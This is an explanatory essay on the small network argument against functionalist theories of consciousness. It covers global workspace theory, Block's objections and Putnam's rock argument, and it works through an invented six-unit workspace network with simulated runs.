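# The small network argument against functionalist theories of consciousness

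## What functionalist theories of consciousness claim

The small network argument is an objection to scientific theories of consciousness. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) observes that for each leading theory, one can design a network of a few model neurons that meets the theory's conditions for consciousness, although hardly anybody would call such a network conscious. So either the network is conscious after all, or the theory leaves out something essential.

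Most of the theories in question are functionalist, meaning that their proponents identify consciousness with something a brain does rather than with what it is made of. How much the argument weakens these theories depends on exactly what their proponents are committed to, which is less clear than one might expect.

### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" has at least two meanings. One is experience itself, such as the taste of coffee or the ache in a tooth. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and since Thomas Nagel's work in the 1970s they have often explained it by saying that there is something it is like to be in such a state. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, conceded that he could not give a non-circular definition of it. One can only offer synonyms and examples and hope that the reader recognizes what is meant.

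The other is availability. Block called a state access-conscious when its content is available for use in reasoning, the rational control of action and speech. He did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. The definition does not include feeling, and whether a state qualifies depends on what the rest of the system can do with its content.

Experience and access normally occur together, so Block used unusual cases to distinguish them. He began with blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Such a patient seems to lack experience of the line, and also access to it, since he can't use the information until somebody asks him to guess. To illustrate access without experience, Block imagined a "superblindsighter"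 who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of the line just comes to mind while he still sees nothing. For the reverse, he described someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

The superblindsighter is imaginary, and not everyone accepts Block's reading of the drill. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene would call a strong but unattended signal "preconscious", meaning that it could become conscious but has not yet. Dehaene (2026) acknowledges in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* that Block and others dispute this. So the examples don't prove that experience and access ever separate in a real brain, but they do show that a theory of one is not automatically a theory of the other.

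The small network argument threatens a theory only so far as the theory is about experience. Few people would object to the claim that a handful of model neurons can make one piece of information available to several others, but the claim that those neurons feel something is harder to accept. According to global workspace theory, a content is conscious when it wins a competition and becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Advocates of the theory disagree about whether it is about experience. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, use "consciousness" to mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, hypothesised that the workspace's broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini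 (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, read the theory as covering both conscious access and phenomenal consciousness.

### Functionalism and the mousetrap

A mousetrap is an example of a thing defined by what it does. It may be a sprung bar on a piece of wood, a glue board, or a bucket with a tipping plank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. By that standard a cat is one too, which shows that if a function is described too loosely, unexpected things will fit the description.

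Functionalists think of mental states in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The activity of certain nerve fibres might fill this role in humans, while something quite different might fill it in a Martian with a silicon brain, who would still be in pain. Different physical states can therefore realise the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. This was a large part of functionalism's appeal, because the rival view, which equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our sensations.

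A functionalist who accepts that Martians could have minds cannot dismiss a small artificial network because it contains no living cells. Nor can she dismiss it for being small, unless size affects whether it fills the role. But she can deny that it fills the role, which is easy in the pain example because that role includes beliefs and desires, and a network of five model neurons does not have these in any obvious sense. So functionalism alone does not imply that tiny networks have minds. It is harder to deny that a tiny network fills the role when a theory specifies the role in a few abstract conditions, as neuroscientific theories of consciousness tend to do.

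Some people who accept functionalism about belief or memory don't extend it to experience. Block thought that functionalism fails for experience. Dehaene, by contrast, describes consciousness in his lecture as a computational property that goes with a certain type of information processing, and infers that machines could have it.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and correlates

Oxygen is a necessary condition for an ordinary fire, because nothing burns without it, but it isn't sufficient, because a room can contain oxygen without being on fire. A sufficient condition is one that always results in a fire when it is met. Fuel, oxygen and enough heat together come much closer to that.

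The condition a theory proposes is necessary for experience if everything that has experience meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it has experience. To call the condition a correlate is to make the weaker claim that it and experience occur together within some population, usually awake human adults. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* reproduces a standard definition, on which a neural correlate of consciousness is a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for corresponding states of consciousness. The phrase "under certain conditions" covers everything the experimenter takes for granted in her subjects, such as a living body and the rest of a functioning brain.

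Finding a correlate of consciousness in a system does not show that the system is conscious. In *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, Dehaene and Changeux (2011) identified a broad positive wave in the scalp's electrical activity, roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, as the most consistent correlate of a person having seen something. An engineer could reproduce this wave with a signal generator, but nobody would conclude that the generator sees.

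Suppose that someone builds a very simple system that has C, and that we are confident it lacks E. This would refute the claim that C is sufficient for E. It would not refute the claim that C is necessary, just as a room with oxygen but no fire does not refute the claim that fires need oxygen. Refuting that claim would require a case of E without C. Nor would the system refute a claim about what goes together in awake human adults, since that claim does not cover simple systems. A small network can therefore test only a claim of sufficiency, and the test relies on our confidence that the system lacks experience, which no measurement can supply. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that we can check theories only against our own experience and the reports of people like us, and a toy network provides neither.

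### Global workspace theory as a list of conditions

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. In passages collected in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Many unconscious specialized processors compete or cooperate for access to it, with no central executive assigning their tasks. Those that gain access can send a message to every other processor able to interpret it.

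Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues turned this into a hypothesis about the brain, the global neuronal workspace. In their version the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, especially plentiful in the prefrontal cortex, that link distant areas in both directions. Without the anatomy, their proposal comes to five functional conditions:

1. The system contains specialised processes that run in parallel, each on its own kind of material. In the brain they deal with perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention, and they can do a great deal without consciousness.
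2. These processes compete for a workspace of limited capacity. In an effect known as the attentional blink, a person who has just consciously seen one stimulus often misses a second that follows within a few hundred milliseconds, apparently because the first still occupies the workspace.
3. The winning content ignites. A weak signal fades away, whereas a signal above a threshold sets off a sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity, while inhibition silences the workspace neurons that code for anything else. Mashour and colleagues cite recordings in which brain activity on "seen" and "unseen" trials abruptly diverges some 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.
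4. The workspace broadcasts that content to all the specialised processes connected to it.
5. The content remains available for a while. Loops between the workspace and the specialised processes can keep it active after the stimulus has gone, so that the person can still remember it, reason from it or report it.

Dehaene illustrates the theory with a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on, and asks why she is aware of the light when the car is not. On the workspace view, the car's signal travels only from a sensor to a lamp. The signal in the driver's brain may also stay local while she is thinking about something else. Once it wins the competition and ignites, the same information reaches the systems for speech, memory, planning and movement, so she can mention the light, recall where the last petrol station was and change lanes. Dehaene treats a system's capacity to monitor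 itself and detect its own errors and uncertainty as a separate ability.

The list has no official version. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared several attempts to write one. They treat a set of four conditions, which Patrick Butlin and colleagues published in 2023, as the most influential: parallel specialised modules, a workspace of limited capacity with selective attention, broadcast to all modules, and attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can query one module after another during a complex task. The set does not include ignition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would also drop the limit on capacity. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would hardly stop being conscious. These disagreements matter for small networks because each condition a theorist removes makes the list easier to meet with a few neurons,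 while a requirement like querying modules in succession calls for more machinery than broadcast alone.

It is also unclear whether any version of the list is meant to be sufficient for consciousness. Baars wrote that conscious experience is "closely associated with" a global workspace, which would also fit a mere correlate. Albantakis adopts the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious interpretation. On the cautious interpretation, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults. On the ambitious one, specialised modules that compete for a workspace, together with broadcast, are evidence of consciousness in any system. Small networks are not counterexamples to the cautious interpretation, but it also implies nothing about infants, animals or machines. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* argues, in relation to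 animals, that having an intact human workspace is plausibly sufficient for consciousness, but that the theory doesn't specify how far this condition could be relaxed before it stopped being sufficient.

Some workspace theorists nonetheless claim more than the cautious interpretation does. Dehaene's remark about machines makes little sense on that interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explicitly say that all and only the systems with the right functional role are conscious, at least as a matter of natural law. The small network argument is a real problem for theorists like them.

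### Three other theories

Global workspace theory is the fullest example of a functionalist theory, but the argument also targets others. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state.

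Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, is not functionalist. Its proponents identify consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, meaning the ways its parts affect one another that can't be reduced to the parts taken separately, and they express the amount as a number, phi. Albantakis, who works on the theory, explains that it is about a system's causal structure rather than what the system does. Two systems can respond to every input with the same output, and even pass through the same sequence of overall states, but still differ in phi because their components interact differently.

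The argument still applies to integrated information theory, because it requires only a condition that is supposed to suffice for consciousness and that a small system can meet. That condition can concern structure instead of function. Herzog and colleagues had already included among their targets an earlier measure of complexity, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. Albantakis does not try to exempt the theory from the argument. She thinks any complete theory must accept its own criteria as sufficient in every system that satisfies them, however simple.

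### Units, weights and loops

The networks in this debate consist of units. A unit is a drastically simplified neuron. It receives numbers from other units or from outside, multiplies each by a weight that stands for the strength of the connection, and adds up the results. In the simplest kind, the unit switches on if the sum reaches a threshold θ and otherwise stays off:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

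Here each x is an input and each w is its weight. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both with a weight of 1. If its threshold is 2, it switches on only when both inputs are on, but if its threshold is 1, either input is enough. An input with a negative weight can keep the unit off. If the threshold is 1 and the second weight is changed to −1, the unit switches on only when the first input is on and the second is off.

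Like their critics, theorists of consciousness use small models. Dehaene and Changeux published a workspace simulation in 1998. *Apophatic science* describes its input as four units for colour words and four for colours. Albantakis reports that the typical example in the literature on integrated information has three to six units, each either on or off.

The arrangement of the connections matters as much as the number of units. In a feedforward network, activity runs from input to output and dies away when the input stops. A recurrent connection carries activity back, directly or through other units, to where it came from. Suppose units A and B each send the other a connection of weight 1, and both have a threshold of 1. A brief outside pulse switches A on. One step later, A switches B on and, with the pulse over, goes off. At the next step, B switches A on again. The activity goes back and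 forth indefinitely, so two units are enough to hold a trace of an input that has ended. Herzog and colleagues' first example of a network that some theory would have to count as conscious is also a pair of neurons with connections in both directions.

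## The 2007 argument, premise by premise

A psychophysicist, a philosopher and a computational neuroscientist wrote the original three-page paper, which appeared in a special issue of the journal *Neural Networks*. Herzog and colleagues identified four kinds of brain process that researchers had proposed to explain consciousness: recurrent computation, winner-take-all competition, synchronised or oscillating activity, and closed loops of perception and action. For each, they described a tiny network that has the process but, in their view, is not conscious.

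Herzog and colleagues read Lamme as claiming that recurrence is enough for consciousness. On that view, the looped pair of neurons described earlier is conscious, because recurrence requires only two neurons.

In a winner-take-all competition, neurons suppress one another until only the one with the strongest input remains active. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg proposed that conscious states arise when this winner enters into "resonance" with the neurons that feed it. The winner sends back a pattern of expected input, and if this matches the actual input, the two levels keep each other active. A minimal version has three competing neurons, three input neurons connected to all of them, and perhaps a seventh neuron to control "vigilance", which sets how close the match must be. Herzog and colleagues considered seven neurons enough for resonant states that support learning and working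 memory.

They needed just three interconnected neurons firing together to get synchrony. Their perception-action device was a thermostat, which they modelled as a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron that switches a heater on and off. The output neuron has no connection back to the sensory neuron. The loop closes through the room, because the heater warms the air whose temperature the sensory neuron measures.

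Herzog and colleagues never defined "small", but the networks they described have between two and nine neurons. John Taylor, one of the theorists they were criticising, put the figure at 10 to 100 or so in a commentary quoted in the blog post *The Small Network Argument* (2009). The exact number doesn't matter much, as long as the network is so simple that few people would be inclined to call it conscious.

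### Adding attention, cognition, size and complexity

Herzog and colleagues considered four things that consciousness might require beyond recurrence or synchrony, and thought that none of them solved the problem.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë had argued that perception is a closed loop of action and information processing, and that it becomes conscious when attention and planning come into play. For example, someone can drive for miles on autopilot and consciously notice a traffic sign only when she has to think about her route. Herzog and colleagues replied that attention requires only one extra input to the network, from a second group of neurons that might also be very small. But they didn't say how many neurons planning would take, and planning a route seems considerably harder than boosting one signal over another.

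On cognition, they answered that a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most humans do, presumably without being conscious. They also cited experiments suggesting that people can attend and think without consciousness. The calculator example shows that being good at one narrow task isn't enough for consciousness, but it has less force against someone who thinks consciousness requires a broad range of abilities working together.

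To test whether size is the missing condition, they imagined a line of neurons, each connected only to its neighbours on the left and right. They saw no obvious reason why ten billion neurons arranged like this should be more capable of creating consciousness than three. Unlike the small networks in the other examples, this one can serve as a counterexample to the combined condition "recurrent and very large". So these systems seem unconscious because their organisation is simple, and the number of neurons is only a rough guide to that simplicity.

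The last candidate was complexity. Tononi and Edelman had proposed looking for a functional cluster, a group of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network but has a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues described nine neurons in three groups of three. By making the connections between groups as weak as they liked, they could make each group stand out as a cluster. To give a cluster a rich repertoire, they allowed each neuron many possible states instead of just "on" and "off". A neuron's state is a string of p bits, so it has 2ᵖ possible values. The three neurons in a cluster settle on a shared string by majority vote, taking 100 milliseconds over the first bit, 50 over the second, 25 over the third, and so on. The total time is

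100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds,

which is always less than 200. However large p is, the cluster agrees on one of 2ᵖ states within a fifth of a second.

The arithmetic is right, but the network's range of states comes mostly from within its neurons. Three on-off units have only eight joint states, and nine have 512. If p is 10, each neuron in the cluster needs 1,024 distinguishable states, and the last vote has to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, shorter than a typical nerve impulse. Herzog and colleagues offered this as a formal model, not a realistic one, but a critic could still fairly say that the network is small only in its number of parts.

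The 2007 paper also takes the candidates one at a time, though a theorist might want several at once. This isn't a serious difficulty for the simpler ingredients, since a network of no more than a dozen or so neurons could combine a recurrent pair, a seven-neuron competition and an attentional input. But the paper contains no network that meets all the conditions of an elaborate theory.

### What the authors concluded

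Herzog and colleagues described attention, recurrence and complexity as "often trivially necessary rather than sufficient". More precisely, they thought that each is an indispensable part of some larger condition that would be sufficient. Their argument that recurrence is necessary was based on timing. Researchers often assume that consciousness arises only several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus. A single neuron's membrane holds a signal much more briefly than that, so the brain must have loops to keep the signal going in the meantime. The small networks do not support this separate argument, because they can test only claims of sufficiency.

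They also rejected the view, which they attributed to philosophers such as David Chalmers, that consciousness is beyond the reach of science. They wanted the argument to serve as a benchmark for theories, like the standard data sets that had helped to structure research in machine learning. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) later included it in a checklist for comparing theories. But they ended the 2007 paper more pessimistically, because they did not see how computational approaches could escape the argument without appealing to "unspecific or even mysterious forces".

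Some of what people now associate with the argument came later. Herzog and colleagues never used the word "functionalism". They mentioned a workspace only in passing, in connection with O'Regan and Noë, and did not build one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Herzog and colleagues for what they call the small model objection, but illustrate it with a five-neuron workspace of their own. They also explained that the problem is so widespread because scientists prefer simple theories, and a functional role that is simple to state will often be simple to build. On their view, a functionalist theory that avoided the objection would be less attractive in one important respect.

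### The argument in steps

Applied to a single theory, the argument runs as follows:

1. According to the theory, any system that meets condition C is conscious.
2. Some network of a few units meets C.
3. That network is not conscious.
4. Therefore C is not sufficient for consciousness.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. If Cx means "x meets C", Ex means "x is conscious" and n is the network, then Cn and ¬En together imply ¬∀x(Cx → Ex). The derivation doesn't use the theory's claim that C is sufficient for consciousness, but the list includes that claim because without it the conclusion wouldn't contradict the theory.

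A defender of the theory must therefore deny either that the theory treats C as sufficient for consciousness, that the network meets C, or that the network lacks consciousness.

Grossberg denies that resonance is sufficient for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that he had claimed only that all conscious states are resonant, not that all resonant states are conscious. Grossberg (2021), commenting on the later checklist, made the same point in a heading: "All conscious states are resonant states, but not conversely". So a resonant network of seven neurons isn't a counterexample to anything he asserts. But he still needs to explain which resonant states are conscious, and that explanation will supply a new condition, which critics can then try to meet with another small network. If he doesn't explain this, Herzog and colleagues can say that this is what they meant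 by calling the theories incomplete.

Whether the network meets C depends on how demanding C is. "Attention" can mean an input that strengthens one signal at the expense of others, which a handful of neurons can provide. It can also mean what a person does when she searches a crowd for a friend, which draws on memory, expectation and a purpose. Herzog and colleagues chose undemanding readings throughout. This was fair where the theorists had said nothing more specific, but a theorist who meant the richer ability can reasonably object.

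The paper makes a stronger and a weaker claim about whether the small networks are conscious. Near the beginning, Herzog and colleagues state that the small network "does not exhibit consciousness". In their summary, they say only that "one would not like to assign consciousness" to it. That reluctance could be mistaken, so the weaker claim leaves open whether a few neurons can be conscious. Herzog and colleagues knew that some people would accept that they can, and cited Lamme as an example. They objected that it then becomes hard to explain why a brain full of tiny conscious networks has one unified consciousness instead of many.

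I think of these options as costing different things, and which one is cheapest varies from theory to theory.

### Why functionalism survives

Functionalists about experience hold that some functional condition suffices for it. The argument shows at most that particular conditions don't. To refute functionalism in general, it would have to show that every functional condition a theorist might propose can be met by some small network that isn't conscious. But some conditions are too demanding for small networks. Nine on-off units, for example, have only 512 joint states, so they can't remember which of a thousand different things they have just seen, and the full functional organisation of a human being is vastly more demanding than that. It remains an open question whether anyone can specify a condition that is rich enough to exclude small networks without being arbitrary. When Herzog and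 colleagues say that computational approaches seem unable to escape the argument, they are challenging the people who pursue those approaches, but they haven't proved the claim.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that neurofunctionalism easily escapes the argument. Neurofunctionalists hold that the functional roles that matter are so rich that only human brains can fill them. This excludes a five-neuron network, but it also excludes a Martian with a silicon brain, and the idea that such a Martian could feel pain was one of the main reasons for being a functionalist.

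Herzog and colleagues thought that similar considerations also applied to non-functionalist proposals that link consciousness to a particular type of synapse, or to biological tissue itself. They did not explain how, but presumably a few living neurons in a dish would serve as the small network. If so, requiring a particular material doesn't solve the problem unless one also specifies how the material must be organised.

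### Block's nation and his simple machine

The complaint that functionalists attribute minds to things that lack them is much older than the 2007 paper. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called this fault "liberalism". He called the opposite fault, withholding mental states from things that have them, "chauvinism", and argued that no version of functionalism can avoid both.

Block's best-known examples start from a machine table, which lists what a system will do and which state it will enter next for every combination of current state and input. Block illustrated this with a machine that sells a Coke for a dime. When the machine is in its resting state, a dime produces a Coke. A nickel produces nothing but puts the machine into a second state, in which another nickel produces a Coke. According to the version of functionalism Block was attacking, a person also has a machine table,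 though an immensely longer one, and each of her mental states is a state in that table.

Block then imagined a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head. Lights on the wall show input from the sense organs, buttons control the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man is responsible for a single entry in your table. One of them waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". None of them needs to understand anything else, but together they have your functional organisation. In a second version, the billion people of China do the job for an hour, using two-way radios linked to an artificial body, while satellites display the card. If functionalism is true and you would have had a toothache during that hour, then the system made up of China and the body has one. Block thought it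 at least prima facie doubtful that the system would feel anything.

This example keeps all of a human being's functional organisation and changes what carries it out. The small network argument instead removes nearly all of the organisation, and can use ordinary neurons or units that behave like them. So a reply that works against one may fail against the other.

A functionalist can reply that the role of a conscious state is far more complicated than the two-neuron loop, but this reply doesn't work for the nation of China, which by hypothesis has the complete functional organisation. She might instead object that the nation is a strange case because its parts have minds of their own. Hilary Putnam had already suggested ruling out such systems, to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block answered with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly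 like elementary particles. He argued that if your body gradually came to consist of these spaceships, you would still feel pain. Even if Block's answer fails, the objection doesn't apply to small networks, because nobody thinks that a model neuron has a mind.

The examples also differ in how confident one can be that the system feels nothing. The nation of China would make its artificial body wince, complain and hold a conversation just as you would. Block argued that its winces are not good evidence of pain, because somebody designed the system to mimic you. He admitted, though, that intuitions about such cases are fallible, and that a lump of grey brain tissue doesn't look likely to have experiences either. A pair of neurons passing a pulse back and forth does nothing that suggests experience. The small network argument therefore rests on a more secure intuition, but it threatens only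 theories whose conditions for consciousness are easy to meet, whereas Block's example threatens functionalism in general.

A closer ancestor of the small network argument appears in a less famous passage of the same paper. Block considered a toy theory on which pain is a state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes a cry of "ouch" and a second state, worry, which wrinkles the brow. He remarked that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way, but no pain. This is the small network argument applied to a different theory. In *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, Speaks (2018) says the natural reply is that the real role of pain is much more complicated, and presents the nation of China as Block's answer to that reply. Herzog and colleagues, who don't cite Block's paper,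 could stay with the simple machine because they were criticising theories that neuroscientists actually held, and some of those theories have conditions not much longer than those in Block's toy theory.

The small network argument is hard to answer by simply adding a requirement to the theory, because a change that avoids liberalism, one of Block's two faults, can introduce the other, chauvinism. A theorist could say that a conscious system must have at least a billion neurons, or must be alive. This would exclude the small networks, but unless she can explain why the number of neurons or being alive should matter, her theory risks denying consciousness to systems that have it.

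### Rocks, walls and loose mappings

Another family of arguments also ends with absurdly simple things having minds. In 1988, Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running whatever program the brain runs. Shagrir notes that these claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

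Putnam's method treats a rock as implementing a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, the rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can call its conditions during that time s₁ to s₇, and define "A" as being in any of s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇ and "B" as being in any of s₂, s₄ or s₆. Under this description the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. With a different grouping, it would have implemented a different machine.

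Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system implements a machine only if it would reliably make the right transitions, under different circumstances, from every state in the machine's table, including states it never enters. Putnam's grouping, made after the event, matches only one sequence of states and doesn't cover what the rock would have done if a passing truck had shaken it. Chalmers found that even this requirement is too weak for some simple machines, since any object containing a clock and a dial can satisfy it. He therefore proposed describing minds as machines whose states have several components. To implement one of these, a system needs a separate physical part for each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the machine's rules specify. No realistic rock meets this standard for a complicated machine.

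The two-neuron loop does meet it for the simple machine that a theory of recurrence would describe. Its two units are separate parts, and at each step each one takes on the other's previous state. Writing 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the rules are 10 → 01, 01 → 10, 00 → 00 and 11 → 11. If the loop starts at 10, it alternates between two states, just as Putnam's rock is supposed to. But it would also have followed the rules if it had started at 00 or 11, and anyone can check this by switching the units on and off, without having to choose a convenient description afterwards.

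So a functionalist who accepts Chalmers's answer to Putnam can't reuse it here. A tighter definition of computation doesn't exclude a network that was built to carry out the computation in question. Searle allowed that a tighter definition could probably rule out walls that run Wordstar, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because on his view nothing computes except relative to an observer who interprets it. Chalmers argued that if a machine is complex enough to be a plausible basis for a mind, then anything that implements it will be complex enough to plausibly have one. That is reassuring only if the theory describes a complex machine, and the networks in the 2007 paper are a problem for theories that don't describe one.

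## A global workspace built from six units

The closest thing to a published miniature workspace is a five-neuron network that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described in a paragraph. Two sensory neurons feed a workspace of two neurons, one for ignition and one for processing. The processing neuron drives an action neuron that moves a robotic limb, and can also send information back to the sensory neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this network came close to meeting their conditions for consciousness, and that a few more neurons might meet them completely. But they gave no weights or thresholds, so readers can't check whether the signals compete or whether anything ignites.

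The network below, with six units and specific numerical values, is an invented example to show what the conditions require. Herzog and colleagues did not propose it, and it differs from their seven-neuron competition.

### The wiring

Units A and B are the specialists. A responds to one stimulus, of strength a, and B responds to another, of strength b. For example, A could detect a light on the left and B a light on the right. Units WA and WB make up the workspace. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and WA stands for the content "left" while WB stands for "right". M is an action unit and R is a memory unit.

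The specialists follow these rules:

A = a + 0.1 WA − 0.1 WB

B = b + 0.1 WB − 0.1 WA

The workspace units take one step to respond:

WA is on at the next step if A + 0.8 WA − 1.0 WB ≥ 0.6

WB is on at the next step if B + 0.8 WB − 1.0 WA ≥ 0.6

The last two units read the current state of the workspace:

M = WA − WB

R = M, or R's previous value if M is 0

The weight of 0.8 is on a connection from each workspace unit to itself, which can keep the unit on without outside input. The weight of −1.0 lets each workspace unit suppress the other. M is 1 when only WA is on, which could mean "turn left", and −1 when only WB is on. R's rule is slightly too complex for a simple unit, but two ordinary on-off units, each with a connection to itself, could implement it.

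### Four runs

Every unit starts each run at 0. The fourth run begins exactly like the second, so the table shows it only from step 2, when the new stimulus arrives.

| Run | Step | a | b | A | B | WA | WB | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak stimulus | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Stronger stimulus, then nothing | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
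| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Two stimuli together | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Late arrival | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first run, A responds to the light with an output of 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so WA stays off however long the light lasts, and M and R receive nothing.

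In the second run, 0.7 is enough to switch WA on. After the stimulus ends, WA receives 0.1 from A and 0.8 from itself. The total of 0.9 is above the threshold, so WA stays on indefinitely. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore enough to produce a lasting effect on the rest of the network, where before there was none.

In the third run both stimuli are above the threshold, so both workspace units come on at step 1. M receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off. The workspace units now suppress each other. WA's total is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.7, so it stays on, but WB's is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.5, which is too low to keep it on. From step 2 only WA is on, and M and R follow it. This happens only if the stimuli last into step 1. If both end after step 0, each workspace unit's total is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and both go off.

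The fourth run uses the same b of 0.7 that would have ignited WB in an empty workspace. With WA already on, B's output falls to 0.6 and WB's total is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The stimulus would need a strength of at least 1.7 to ignite WB. *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) reports a similar result from a much more realistic simulation, in which an ignited state blocked signals from outside. Dehaene and Changeux compared that blocking to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a mental task fail to notice a conspicuous but irrelevant stimulus.

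### Two faults and a seventh unit

The competition works less well than the third run suggests. If a and b are both 0.8 or more, both workspace units stay on for as long as the stimuli last, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6. M receives 0 throughout. If both stimuli are at least 0.6 but below 0.8, the workspace units come on together, go off together and come on again, and M still receives 0. So when both signals are strong enough to ignite, the stronger one wins only if it is at least 0.8 and the other is below 0.8. By contrast, people shown a different image in each eye see first one image and then the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite this effect, called binocular rivalry, as evidence for a bottleneck in human experience.

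One could fix this by updating the workspace units one at a time, so that whichever turned on first would block the other. But it would do so even if its signal were weaker.

The other fault is that once WA is on, no stimulus of ordinary strength can turn it off, so the network keeps a record of a flash of light forever. It needs a seventh unit, C, to clear the workspace. Suppose C comes on one step after either workspace unit does, stays on until one step after both have gone off, and sends each of them an input of −1.5. A flash of 0.7 at step 0 then turns WA on for steps 1 and 2, after which C turns it off. R still holds the value 1, so it now does something that the workspace doesn't.

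This change also gives the network a crude attentional blink. A one-step flash of b = 0.7 fails to ignite WB if it comes one, two or three steps after the first flash, but succeeds if it comes four steps after. WA suppresses WB during the first two of those steps, and C suppresses it during the third.

### Checking the conditions

The table compares the original six units with the five workspace conditions set out earlier and three more that some theorists require. A "thin" reading is one where the network satisfies a condition's wording but perhaps not what a theorist meant by it.

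| Condition | What the six units do | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised processes in parallel | A and B each respond to their own stimulus at the same time | On a thin reading |
| Competition for a workspace of limited capacity | WA and WB suppress each other | Plainly in runs 3 and 4, but not when both stimuli are 0.8 or more |
| Ignition | A signal of 0.6 or more switches on a state that sustains itself | Plainly |
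| Broadcast | The workspace state reaches all four other units | On a thin reading of "global" |
| Content remains available | WA stays on, and R stores its content | Plainly for storage, not at all for reasoning |
| The workspace influences what enters it | WA strengthens A and weakens B | On a thin reading |
| The workspace manipulates its content | It only holds and passes on one of two values | Not at all |
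| The workspace queries processes in succession | It stays with the first winner | Not at all |

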